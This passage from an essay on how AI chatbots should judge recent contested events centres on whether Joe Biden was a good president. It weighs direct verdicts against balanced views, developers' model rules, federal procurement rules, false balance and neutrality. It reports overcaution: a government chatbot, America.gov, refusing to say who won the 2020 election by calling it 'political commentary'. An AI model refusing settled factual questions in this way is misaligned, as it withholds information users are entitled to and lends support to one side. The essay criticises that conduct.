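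> Biden was probably about average or slightly better as a president, by the standards historians usually apply. He signed major laws on infrastructure, energy and semiconductors, and he helped the economy recover from the pandemic. But pandemic spending very likely added to inflation, his administration handled the withdrawal from Afghanistan badly, and he stayed in the 2024 race too long. In twenty years, historians will probably rank him near 20th of the 45 presidents so far, with about a 60% chance that they put him in the top half, but anywhere from 9th to 33rd would be unsurprising. Confidence in these figures is low because they rest on six earlier presidents and on two surveys that ended before his last year in office. The estimate should rise if his energy and semiconductor programs survive, and fall if his papers show that he was often unable to do the job. If you care most about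 stable prices, you may reasonably rate him lower.

This answer is more useful than "it is too early to say", and more current than the scholars' rankings. It also exposes the model to much more criticism, because the model had to choose what to put in the first paragraph, whereas the forecast came from arithmetic. A user can dispute the claim that he stayed in the race too long, or ask why the answer lists these laws and leaves out immigration and Gaza.

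### Arbitrary comparisons

A critic can object that the method depends on which past cases the model picks, which statisticians call the reference class problem. The choice makes a large difference for Biden. The worst events of George W. Bush's presidency also came after his first Siena rating. He fell 12 places, and a similar fall would take Biden from 19th to 31st. Jimmy Carter, like Biden, was a one-term Democrat who governed during high inflation. He rose from 33rd to 24th in Siena's surveys between 1982 and 2022, and a similar rise would take Biden to 10th. A model with a political slant could reach either result without stating anything false.

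Strong evidence makes the starting point less important. After four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, a model that began with a probability of 0.3 reaches 0.97 and one that began at 0.7 reaches 0.99. After only one such piece, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.88. This reply therefore works best for well-documented events and worst for the recent events at issue here.

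A better remedy is to use several comparison groups and let the answer reflect their disagreement. The range from 9th to 33rd covers the results from both Bush and Carter, so the choice between them changes the central estimate but not the conclusion that Biden could finish almost anywhere outside the very top and bottom. A developer could also set the rule for choosing comparisons before applying it to any particular president. Neither remedy removes the need for judgement, but historians who compare Biden with Carter or Lyndon Johnson make the same kind of choice and seldom state it.

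### Verdicts that never resolve

A critic can also object that no later event settles whether a verdict on a president was right. A model could give bad verdicts for years, with carefully stated probabilities, and its developer would have no score that revealed the problem, because good scores on factual claims and forecasts don't show that the verdicts are sound.

The averaging rule allows a partial check on a model's credences without knowing the final answer. If the credences obey the rule, the squares of their changes add up, on average, to at most *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's starting credence. For a starting credence of 0.5, the limit is 0.25.

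Suppose a developer gives a model the news about a president one month at a time, and its credence in some claim goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then back to 0.8. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.16, for a total of 0.41. One such path could be due to chance, but if the average total over hundreds of claims is above the limit, the model is overreacting to news. If its credences tend to drift in a predictable direction, it is reacting too slowly.

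This test catches a model whose answers change with the headlines, which is probably a common fault in judging recent events. Good judgement requires passing it, but passing is nowhere near sufficient, because a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes perfectly, and so does one whose answers are consistent but biased.

### Values in the verdict

Even complete evidence wouldn't determine how much weight a model should give price stability, jobs, honesty or peace. Simonton reports that experts' ratings of presidents' character and integrity don't closely track their overall ratings, and he considers Woodrow Wilson a great president but not a great person, and Carter the reverse. A user who cares most about integrity could accept every fact in the historians' books and still reject their ranking. Henderson and Gochenour describe another ranking, in which the economists Richard Vedder and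 Lowell Gallaway credit presidents only for low inflation and for shrinking federal spending as a share of the economy, a standard that archival evidence couldn't prove mistaken.

A defender can reply that a model should state its standard and test whether the verdict depends on it, by varying the weight given to each criterion within the range that reasonable people hold. Buchanan rates poorly under almost any set of weights, so a model can call him a poor president with little hedging. But someone could place Biden well above average by giving most weight to legislation and alliances, or well below by giving most weight to inflation and border control, without getting any facts wrong.

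The reply works, but it means that weighing the evidence directly achieves less than promised. When the verdict depends on how different values are weighted, the model can give probabilities for the facts and causes and say which verdict follows from which values. But it can't choose among those values by weighing more evidence, so it has to either adopt its own standard or leave the choice to the user.

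## The case for presenting the range of views, and what developers and governments require

Supporters of presenting the range of views argue that a model should leave the choice of values to the user. Informed people disagree about Biden partly because they care about different things, and the same chatbot serves all of them. A retired saver and a worker who kept a job can both use an accurate account of how pandemic relief affected prices and employment. A single verdict would apply one person's priorities and present the result to the other as a finding. The model should therefore describe each serious position in terms its holders would accept.

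Some evidence suggests that users want this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information to help them decide for themselves, such as a candidate's position on an issue.

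This evidence is weak, however. In a sample of that size, 0.01% is at most about 25 conversations. Also, people who ask whether a former president was any good aren't asking how to vote, and they may well want an opinion.

### Choosing the views and their proportions

A model can't present every view of Biden, so it has to choose which ones to include and how much space to give each. Those choices can bias an answer as much as an explicit verdict would. Wikipedia's editors have argued about this problem for more than twenty years, and their rules are the most developed available.

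Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Wikipedia calls this due weight. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors does not affect its weight. Under the policy, editors should also avoid false balance between fringe views and well-supported ones.

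Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, proposed a test in 2003 for sorting views by how widely they are held. If most experts hold a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent people who do. If almost nobody holds it, it doesn't belong in the main article.

The test works fairly well for Biden, even though no standard reference work on his presidency exists yet. The view that he was an above-average president is easy to find in the scholars' surveys. The view that he was among the worst counts as a significant minority position, since PragerU's respondents ranked him last. An online conspiracy theory that a clone replaced him fails the test.

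Giving views due weight can also ensure that a model includes a minority view that experts later accept. In 1935 W. E. B. Du Bois published *Black Reconstruction in America*, which defended Reconstruction as a serious attempt at democracy when most historians regarded it as a mistake. In 1948, a model that reported only the majority opinion would have left him out, while one that followed Wales's test would have included him as a prominent member of a minority. It would still have given most of the space to historians whose view the profession later abandoned.

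The proportions are harder to set than the list because they depend on whose opinions the model counts. In YouGov's February 2026 survey, half of US adults rated Biden below average or poor, so a 200-word answer in proportion to public opinion would give his critics about 100 words. In the 2024 scholars' survey, Republicans were the only party group to rank him in the bottom half, and they made up 15 of the 154 respondents. An answer in proportion to that panel would give their view about 19 words. (Party is only a rough guide to opinion, since some Democrats surely rated him low and some Republicans rated him high.)

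Wikipedia's rule favors the scholars, but it helps less with a recent president than with an earlier one. Most reliable sources on Biden are still news reports, and journalists write most about whatever is new or dramatic. A count of sources would therefore give a lot of space to the June 2024 debate and very little to, for example, his appointments to the lower courts.

The space each side gets also depends on how the model divides up the views. Suppose it lists three favorable positions on Biden, one each for his laws, his handling of the pandemic and his alliances, but only one critical position. If each position gets equal space, the favorable side gets three quarters of the answer. The tilt would reverse if the model combined the favorable positions into one and split the critical position into three, on inflation, immigration and Afghanistan. One remedy is to divide the answer by topic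 and give the best-supported views on each, but the choice of topics can also favor one side.

Wikipedia's essay on "recentism", which has less authority than a policy, warns against articles that give too much space to recent events. It suggests a test in which editors ask whether a detail will still seem relevant in ten years. The debate would probably pass, because Biden left the race a few weeks later, but the reviews of his memoir probably wouldn't. The test is useful, but editors have to predict an event's significance to apply it.

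Wikipedia also has a safeguard that chatbots lack. Its editors use public discussion pages to argue about how much weight each view should get, everyone sees the same article, and anyone can try to correct it. A chatbot weighs the views in seconds and in private, and may weigh them differently for another user. Published rules for the chatbot partly make up for this lack of public scrutiny.

### OpenAI's rules

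OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the detailed rules in the earlier text are probably still a good guide.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets different defaults for different kinds of questions. On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. On topics with several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and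 evidential support".

The two parts of that last rule usually favor the same view on an old question, because experts have had time to accept the view with the best evidence. On a recent question, they can easily conflict. People may accept a forecast, such as an early estimate of the American Rescue Plan's effect on inflation, before anyone can test it. OpenAI doesn't specify which part should take priority, or whose acceptance counts.

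One of OpenAI's examples resembles the Biden question. A user asks whether the model likes the current or the former president better, which in October 2025 meant Trump or Biden. In the approved reply, the model says it has no personal political beliefs and tries not to pick sides, and it offers to discuss both men's policies and time in office.

The two replies that OpenAI rejects are easy cases. In one, the model calls both presidents great but prefers the current one, and in the other it likes whichever president the user likes. OpenAI doesn't include the hard case, a reasoned verdict that states its evidence and its doubts. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases.

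Under the 2025 text, a model should still argue one side if a user asks it to. For example, it should write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime killed millions. By the same rule, it should write the best case for or against Biden. A model under pressure to pick a side in a debate may flip an imaginary coin.

The 2026 revision appears a little more permissive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can now take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. It is debatable whether "Was Joe Biden a good president?" asks the model to take a side. It is a yes-or-no question, so a direct answer has to take one, but many people who ask it probably want to know what can be said for and against him.

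The revision also organizes the Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz quotes a new passage that warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. Both fit the case for presenting a range of views, although the passage Mowshowitz quotes is about a model that secretly decides what someone really wants, not one that openly states its opinion of a president and gives reasons.

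### How sure a model should be

OpenAI's 2025 text also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge, because that also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

Suppose the outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. On average:

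- a confident answer earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2;
- a hedged answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

The confident answer scores higher than hedging whenever *p* is above 0.5, so the model should never hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses 5 points instead of 2, the confident answer scores 7*p* − 5, which beats hedging only when *p* is above 0.8, so the model should hedge when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8.

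OpenAI asks for more caution when a wrong answer could do more harm, which amounts to raising the penalty for a wrong answer. But the scheme works only for questions that have a right answer, so it can guide a model on whether relief spending raised prices but not on whether Biden was a good president.

The 2025 text also tells a model to express doubt by default in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. A model following this default couldn't volunteer a forecast such as the 60% chance that historians place Biden in the top half.

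### Anthropic's rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. Claude should lean towards balanced information, use neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should also try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

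They want Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. A user who asks whether Biden was a good president has solicited an opinion, but the comparison with professionals suggests that Claude may still decline to give it, as a doctor might if a patient asked the same question.

Other passages support giving a direct answer. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They also condemn "epistemic cowardice", which they define as "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers" to avoid controversy or to placate people.

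The passage on official bodies is useful in cases like the withdrawal from Afghanistan. A model can't defer to both the Biden White House and the House Republicans, and it has good reason not to trust either completely.

The constitution doesn't define a good reason to disagree with experts. Having evidence they lacked is surely one, such as evidence from events since scholars last ranked Biden. A model has a much weaker reason if it simply finds its own reading of the inflation data more convincing than the economists'.

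Balance and candor conflict less than they seem to. If a model knows more, it is cowardly to say only that "Opinions on Biden differ", because the user learns nothing. A detailed account of who thinks what, and why, is specific and definite about the facts, and a user can check it. The model is still being cowardly if it includes a weak view only to avoid annoying the people who hold it.

Both companies treat balance as a default that their business customers can change. Anthropic's example is a customer that provides one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI's is a developer that tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. A campaign could presumably build a chatbot that only praises or only attacks Biden. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside customization must not introduce biases or omissions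 that stop users from forming informed opinions.

### Federal rules on AI the government buys

In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and doesn't regulate what a chatbot tells the public. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the order's two principles.

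The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when someone wants facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

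Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. They must include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models, according to a Department of Energy acquisition letter (2026). They must also review existing contracts and modify them where necessary, and they have until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies (GovExec, 2025).

The truth-seeking principle fits recent events better than most of the developers' rules do, because information about recent events is nearly always incomplete and often contradictory. But a model has to do very little to comply. It could say that it's too early to judge, report the scholars' rankings, or estimate Biden's future rank itself, and each answer would comply because it would acknowledge uncertainty.

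The neutrality principle is also less strict than it sounds. A federal employee who asks whether Biden was a good president has arguably prompted a political judgement, so the exception may cover the reply. The order bans only intentional bias, not unintended bias from a model's training data.

The White House also has a stake in how officials apply the principles. The Office of Management and Budget works for the president, and a model that compares Biden with his successor is judging the president its government customers work for. Any administration would have this conflict of interest, and the wording of the principles doesn't favor either party. But a company that wants to keep a contract may prefer its model to avoid the comparison.

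### Where the rules run out

All these rules work best when experts agree on a fact, which a model should report, or when people disagree about values, where it should describe the main positions. Very recent events often fit neither case, because experts haven't studied the evidence yet and nobody knows how much of the disagreement will remain once they have.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing this in its list of the causes of uncertainty, which includes outdated information "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances". Its example is the population of Paraguay, which a model should look up on the web instead of repeating an old census figure. That is sound advice if someone has already published the answer, but no search will find a good study of the effects of a law passed last week.

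The same list includes private information, historical counterfactuals and predictions. The Biden question involves all three, since it depends on what his closed papers contain, what the smaller relief bill that Congress never passed would have done, and what happens to his energy programs. OpenAI tells the model to express uncertainty in such cases but gives it no way to decide which early accounts deserve more trust.

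Anthropic's rule about a lack of empirical consensus applies to recent events in the same way as to old disputes. On the invasion of Iraq, a model can describe two schools of historians that have answered each other's criticisms for years. For an event from last week, the only perspectives may come from the government, its opponents and a few quick commentators. If the model presents those views in proportion to their prominence, the people with the largest stake and the best press offices get the most space.

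A developer could close much of this gap with a short rule. For a recent event, the model would give the date of its latest evidence, identify which views come from people with a stake in the event, and list the evidence still missing. It would also search again each time someone asks, because last month's range of views may be out of date.

OpenAI may expect its models to work out for themselves how to judge recent events. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". That may work well, but users would have no published rule to check the models' judgement against.

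### Showing which views have better support

A list of views can hide how well the evidence supports each of them. For example, one of OpenAI's approved answers from 2025 responds to a user who asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. It gives a paragraph of arguments on each side, including that higher taxes can raise significant revenue but could also discourage investment and drive capital abroad. The answer doesn't include the size of any of these effects, although economists have studied them for decades. A reader who knew nothing about tax would still have little basis for a decision.

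A defender can reply that the model should report the strength of the evidence along with each view. For Biden, this means breaking the overall positions into claims that evidence can support or undermine:

| Claim | Who tends to make it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Relief spending raised inflation | Critics, and many economists | Strong support for the direction, weak for the size |
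| His laws will have a lasting effect | Defenders | He clearly signed them, but his successor is dismantling some of the programs |
| He was unfit for the job before the June 2024 debate | Critics, including some Democrats | Little firm public evidence so far, with his papers still closed |
| The benefits of the spending were worth the higher prices | Defenders | Partly a matter of values, which evidence can't settle |

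The table is more useful than two opposing paragraphs because it shows that critics have the stronger argument on the first claim and that the second and third are still unresolved.

However, a model that rates the evidence for each claim is making its own judgements, which can be wrong. A critic of Biden may reasonably think that the third row understates what his aides have already told reporters. On facts and causes, then, the range-of-views view is close to the direct-evidence view. They still differ on the last row, where a model that presents the range of views won't choose for the user.

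A model using this approach would answer "Was Joe Biden a good president?" roughly as follows:

> Informed people disagree about Biden, partly over the evidence and partly over what matters most. His defenders point to major laws on infrastructure, energy and semiconductors and to the recovery from the pandemic. Scholars surveyed in late 2023 ranked him 14th of 45 presidents, though the Republicans among them ranked him 30th. His critics blame him for inflation, which peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, for his handling of the border and for the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Others like much of his record but think he should never have run again. Pandemic spending almost certainly raised inflation, but estimates of how much vary widely, and some of that spending began under Trump. It is too early to know whether his energy and semiconductor programs will last, and his papers, which may show how well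 he could do the job, are still closed. You will probably rate him above average if you care most about legislation and jobs, and below average if you care most about prices and the border.

This answer will frustrate someone who wanted a yes or a no, but it gives them most of what they need to decide for themselves. Its main weakness is that it leaves out people who judge Biden mainly by his support for Israel during the war in Gaza, many of whom are on the left. They easily pass Wales's test for a significant minority, and including them would make the answer more critical of Biden overall. Neither the developers' rules nor the federal ones specify how much of the answer their view should get.

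## Whether silence or balance is neutral when no consensus exists

A model that declines to judge Biden, or that gives his defenders and critics equal space, seems to stay out of the argument. This apparent neutrality is part of the appeal of both the waiting view and the range-of-views view. Whether the model is neutral depends on what we mean by "neutral" and on how it responds, since several different responses can seem neutral.

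### Five responses that look alike

When asked whether the American Rescue Plan caused most of the inflation of 2021 and 2022, for example, a model could try to avoid taking sides in at least five ways.

| Response | Example | What the model commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't discuss political topics." | Nothing about inflation |
| Suspending judgement | "I've looked at the estimates, and they don't settle it for me." | The evidence it considered is not enough for a belief either way |
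| Giving 50/50 odds | "There's a 50% chance that it did." | The claim is exactly as likely to be true as false |
| Giving equal space | 100 words for the claim and 100 against | Both sides deserve the same attention |
| Reporting that experts have not settled | "Economists still disagree about this." | A fact about economists |

A model can refuse to answer a question even when its training data leave no doubt about the answer. It can accurately report that economists disagree while rating the claim as probably false. It can also create false balance by giving each side 100 words when one side has much better evidence.

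In "Suspended Judgment" (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is a distinct attitude towards a question and takes more than the absence of a belief. Someone who has never heard of the American Rescue Plan has no belief about its effect on prices, but hasn't suspended judgement about it. Neither has someone who starts to think about the question and gets distracted by a phone call. In "Why Suspend Judging?" (2017), Friedman adds that a person who suspends judgement on a question is still inquiring into it.

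Some philosophers think this addition goes too far. Nobody will ever know whether the number of people who watched the June 2024 debate was odd or even, so a sensible person holds no belief either way and doesn't inquire. But the first part of Friedman's account is enough to separate suspended judgement from refusal. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has attitudes, but a developer can find out whether a reply came from weighing evidence or from a filter triggered by words like "Biden". If the model has weighed the evidence, its reply can include what it considered and what would settle the question, which a stock refusal leaves out.

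### Why 50/50 is a substantive claim

People often use a probability of 0.5 to express that they have no idea. This is based on the principle of indifference, under which all possible outcomes get the same probability if there is no reason to favor any of them.

Suppose three people know nothing about how a president's term went, and each treats the outcomes they list as equally likely. The first lists success and failure, so she gives success a probability of 1/2. The second lists success, mixed and failure, and gives success 1/3. The third considers domestic and foreign policy separately. He lists success in both, only at home, only abroad, and in neither, so he gives full success 1/4. Their answers differ only because they divided the possibilities differently.

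Using the first list requires deciding whether mixed presidencies count as successes or failures, even though a defender of 50/50 might prefer that list for being the simplest. By the second person's reasoning, counting them as failures makes failure twice as likely as success, and counting them as successes does the reverse. Choosing between these options requires a judgement about presidents, which can't be based on ignorance alone.

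A starting probability of 0.5 was better justified in the direct-evidence method's forecast of Biden's rank, because half of all presidents are in the top half by definition. No such fact supports a probability of 0.5 for "Biden was a good president".

In "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013), Friedman gives a separate argument against treating suspended judgement as a credence of 0.5. Suppose a woman has no evidence about any of ten unrelated claims and suspends judgement on each. If that meant a credence of 0.5 in each claim, her credence that all ten are true would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. She would have to be almost certain that at least one is false, despite having no evidence about any of them. Friedman thinks she can reasonably suspend judgement on whether any of them is false, too. If so, suspending judgement doesn't correspond to any one credence.

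We can be nearly certain that ten tossed coins didn't all land heads, because we know how coins behave. A critic could reply that near-certainty is also the right attitude here, but that is less convincing for claims that nobody has studied.

### When a lack of agreement shows little

The first argument against treating a non-answer as neutral is that experts may fail to agree for reasons that have little to do with how good the evidence is.

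Often there is no consensus because experts haven't had time to reach one. US unemployment hit 14.7% in April 2020, but the committee that dates recessions didn't announce that one had begun until June. A chatbot that replied in May that the committee had not declared a recession would have been accurate, but it would have badly misled a user who concluded that the economy might be fine.

Strong evidence can also exist for years before experts agree. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. More studies followed, but Britain's Medical Research Council did not call smoking a cause of lung cancer until 1957, and the US Surgeon General's report on smoking did not come out until 1964. A rule of giving both sides equal space until an official body had reached a conclusion would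 have favored the tobacco companies for years.

The tobacco companies also worked to keep the question open. In 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising more research. A 1969 internal memo from Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." If a model stays silent for as long as a public dispute lasts, anyone who benefits from its silence has a reason to prolong the dispute.

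Smoking is an easy example because we now know the early evidence was right. Other early findings have turned out to be wrong, and the argument holds only if strong early evidence is right more often than not, which is an empirical question.

Finally, refusing to answer affects what users learn, though not always for the worse. Someone who asks about last week's event and gets no answer will probably look elsewhere, and may rely on the most prominent accounts, which at that stage tend to come from people with a stake in the event. This is a guess about behavior, and some users will instead turn to a good newspaper and learn more than the chatbot would have told them.

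These arguments show that a lack of expert consensus doesn't make silence neutral, but not that a model should give a verdict. A model would avoid all four problems without giving a verdict if it replied, "Experts haven't studied this yet, but here is the evidence so far, and here is who disputes it."

### False balance in climate coverage

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published the classic measurement of false balance in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They searched for articles on global warming in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543, drew a random sample of 636 and left out opinion pieces. Then they classified how the coverage treated the human contribution to warming:

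- 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation as explanations;
- 35% included both explanations but emphasized the human one;
- 6% emphasized doubts that humans were contributing;
- 6% presented only the human contribution.

The Boykoffs compared this coverage with the conclusions of the IPCC and other scientific bodies, which attributed warming largely to human activity. By that standard, the balanced articles misled readers about the state of the science, even if every quotation in them was accurate. Maxwell Boykoff later found that US newspapers moved closer to the scientific consensus between 2003 and 2006.

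The Boykoffs also found that about 78% of the coverage was balanced on what to do about warming. That result is less damning, because what to do depends partly on how people weigh present costs against future harm, and scientists have no special authority on that weighing.

Their method needs a benchmark, and a recent event usually doesn't have one. Expert opinion shifted even during the period they studied. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that emissions would warm the planet, but it said that the warming so far could be mostly natural, and it didn't expect unequivocal detection of the human effect for at least a decade. In 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. By 2001 it thought that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The same article giving natural and human causes of past warming equal space would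 therefore have been much closer to expert opinion in 1990 than in 2002.

We can score only parts of a balanced answer on Biden the way the Boykoffs scored newspapers. Economists' estimates agree that pandemic support raised inflation, so giving equal space to the view that it had no effect would be false balance. The rest of the answer has no benchmark yet, but that doesn't make an equal split correct. It may turn out to be as biased as the climate coverage, and users will find out only later.

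### Neutral rules and neutral effects

These criticisms all concern the effects of a response. A response can also be neutral in procedure, meaning that the model applies the same rule to everyone, whoever benefits. For example, a referee who awards five penalties to one team and none to the other may have applied the rules correctly to both.

A rule of waiting 12 years before judging any president would help presidents with poor records and hurt those with good ones. But it is reasonable to call the rule fair, because it treats both parties alike.

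Defenders of procedural neutrality can also argue that nobody should aim for neutral effects. Nearly every true statement about Biden helps or hurts him. To leave his reputation unchanged, a model would have to offset each inflation figure with equally good news and guess how each reader would react. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls abandoned neutrality of effect for a similar reason. He thought even fair institutions can't avoid influencing which ways of life attract followers.

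Applying a rule equally isn't enough to make it fair. Anatole France joked in 1894 that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Similarly, a chatbot's owner could ban questions about US presidents' felony convictions, and the ban would apply to every president but help only the one whom a jury has convicted. Fairness also depends on whether the owner set the rule before knowing whom it would help, and whether the reason for the rule applies to every topic it bans. For example, closed archives don't justify refusing to discuss inflation figures, which are already public.

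Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral, because bias enters through its training data, its design and its users. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers: refusing, avoiding a stance, presenting the reasonable views, and giving a biased answer but disclosing the bias. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating all users uniformly, or to the whole market, such as offering models with different leanings that could offset one another.

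On this account, refusal is one of several imperfect techniques, and there is no special reason to call it the neutral one. The title's claim seems right about effects but less clearly right about procedure, because a company can ask its model matching questions about Biden and Trump and correct many of the differences it finds.

If neutrality is a matter of degree, we need a way to measure it. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. All four models received the same definition of neutrality, whose eight criteria included avoiding judgemental language and not stating seriously contested claims as facts. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude rated only 25% neutral. But all four, including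 Grok, rated Grokipedia more biased than Wikipedia.

When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, about 86% of the ratings did not change. They take this as a sign that their definition, which draws on Wikipedia's own policy, didn't favor Wikipedia. It may also mean that the models mostly applied their own standard of neutrality in both rounds. The models' ratings agreed much more on which encyclopedia was more neutral than on how many articles were neutral.

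### America.gov and the 2020 election

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. When Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 presidential election that day, it replied that official federal sources didn't show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). This contradicted Trump, and the answers began to change while he was still speaking at the launch event. When reporters asked again, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

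When a reporter asked the chatbot the next morning who had won the 2020 election, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." But it told the reporter's colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232, according to Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*. Its answers sometimes also depended on how the question was worded. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again telling the article's author that Biden had won.

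Nobody outside the government knows why this happened. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, although Fortune's headline blamed the White House. A former federal technology official told Lotz that the cause could be harmless. The question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides the response. The service also runs on two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may handle such questions differently, and it reuses some stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could explain it, but she said that the chatbot's guardrails could also be aligning its answers with what the president or his party wants.

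Whatever the cause, the refusals treated a settled fact as an open question. Officials, courts and repeated recounts established years ago who won the 2020 election. Whether Biden then governed well is still open. Both questions are politically sensitive, but the usual arguments for delay don't apply to the first.

The best defense of the refusals is that a government service could reasonably limit itself to passports and Medicare and decline all questions about elections, and that anyone can find the 2020 result elsewhere in seconds. But the chatbot didn't consistently keep to that limit. On launch day, when asked whether Trump could run again, it stated that he won in 2016 and 2024. On 30 September, it declined to discuss fraud in 2020 but used official price data to correct Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, The Straits Times reports. A fair test of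 the refusals would have been to ask it at the same time who won each of the last three elections.

The effects weren't neutral either. Only one side disputes the 2020 result, so a government website that calls it "political commentary" lends that side some support.

### Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza

The argument over Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza is much harder, because the verdict itself is disputed. Editors created the article in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" and renamed it "Gaza genocide" in July 2024, after two months of debate. Supporters of the new title argued that scholars broadly agreed with it, according to Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*.

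The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Much of the dispute is about intent. A UN commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and several human rights groups have concluded that Israel committed genocide. Israel denies this and says it acted to destroy Hamas, which led the attack that killed more than 1,100 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and to free the hostages. Some scholars and other governments also reject the charge. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, but it has not yet ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

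In November 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales objected that the site's "Gaza genocide" article described the destruction of the Palestinian people as a fact, although the claim was "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). In an exchange quoted in a draft article for The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, an editor asked him why Wikipedia should give the UN and human rights scholars the same weight as partisan commentators and governments. Wales replied that neutrality demanded it, and that Wikipedia's job was to document the debate without taking sides.

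The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, defended the article as well researched. In its letter, CAIR (2025) called Wales unfit to comment because he has described himself as a strong supporter of Israel and received a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. This background is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

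Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, also thinks the title is biased and the article buries the Israeli perspective. Wikipedia banned him indefinitely in June 2026 while he was promoting a project to make the site more intellectually diverse (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*). The stated reason was canvassing, which means recruiting outsiders to influence a discussion. Sanger denies doing this. Editors deny that they punished him for his views, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*.

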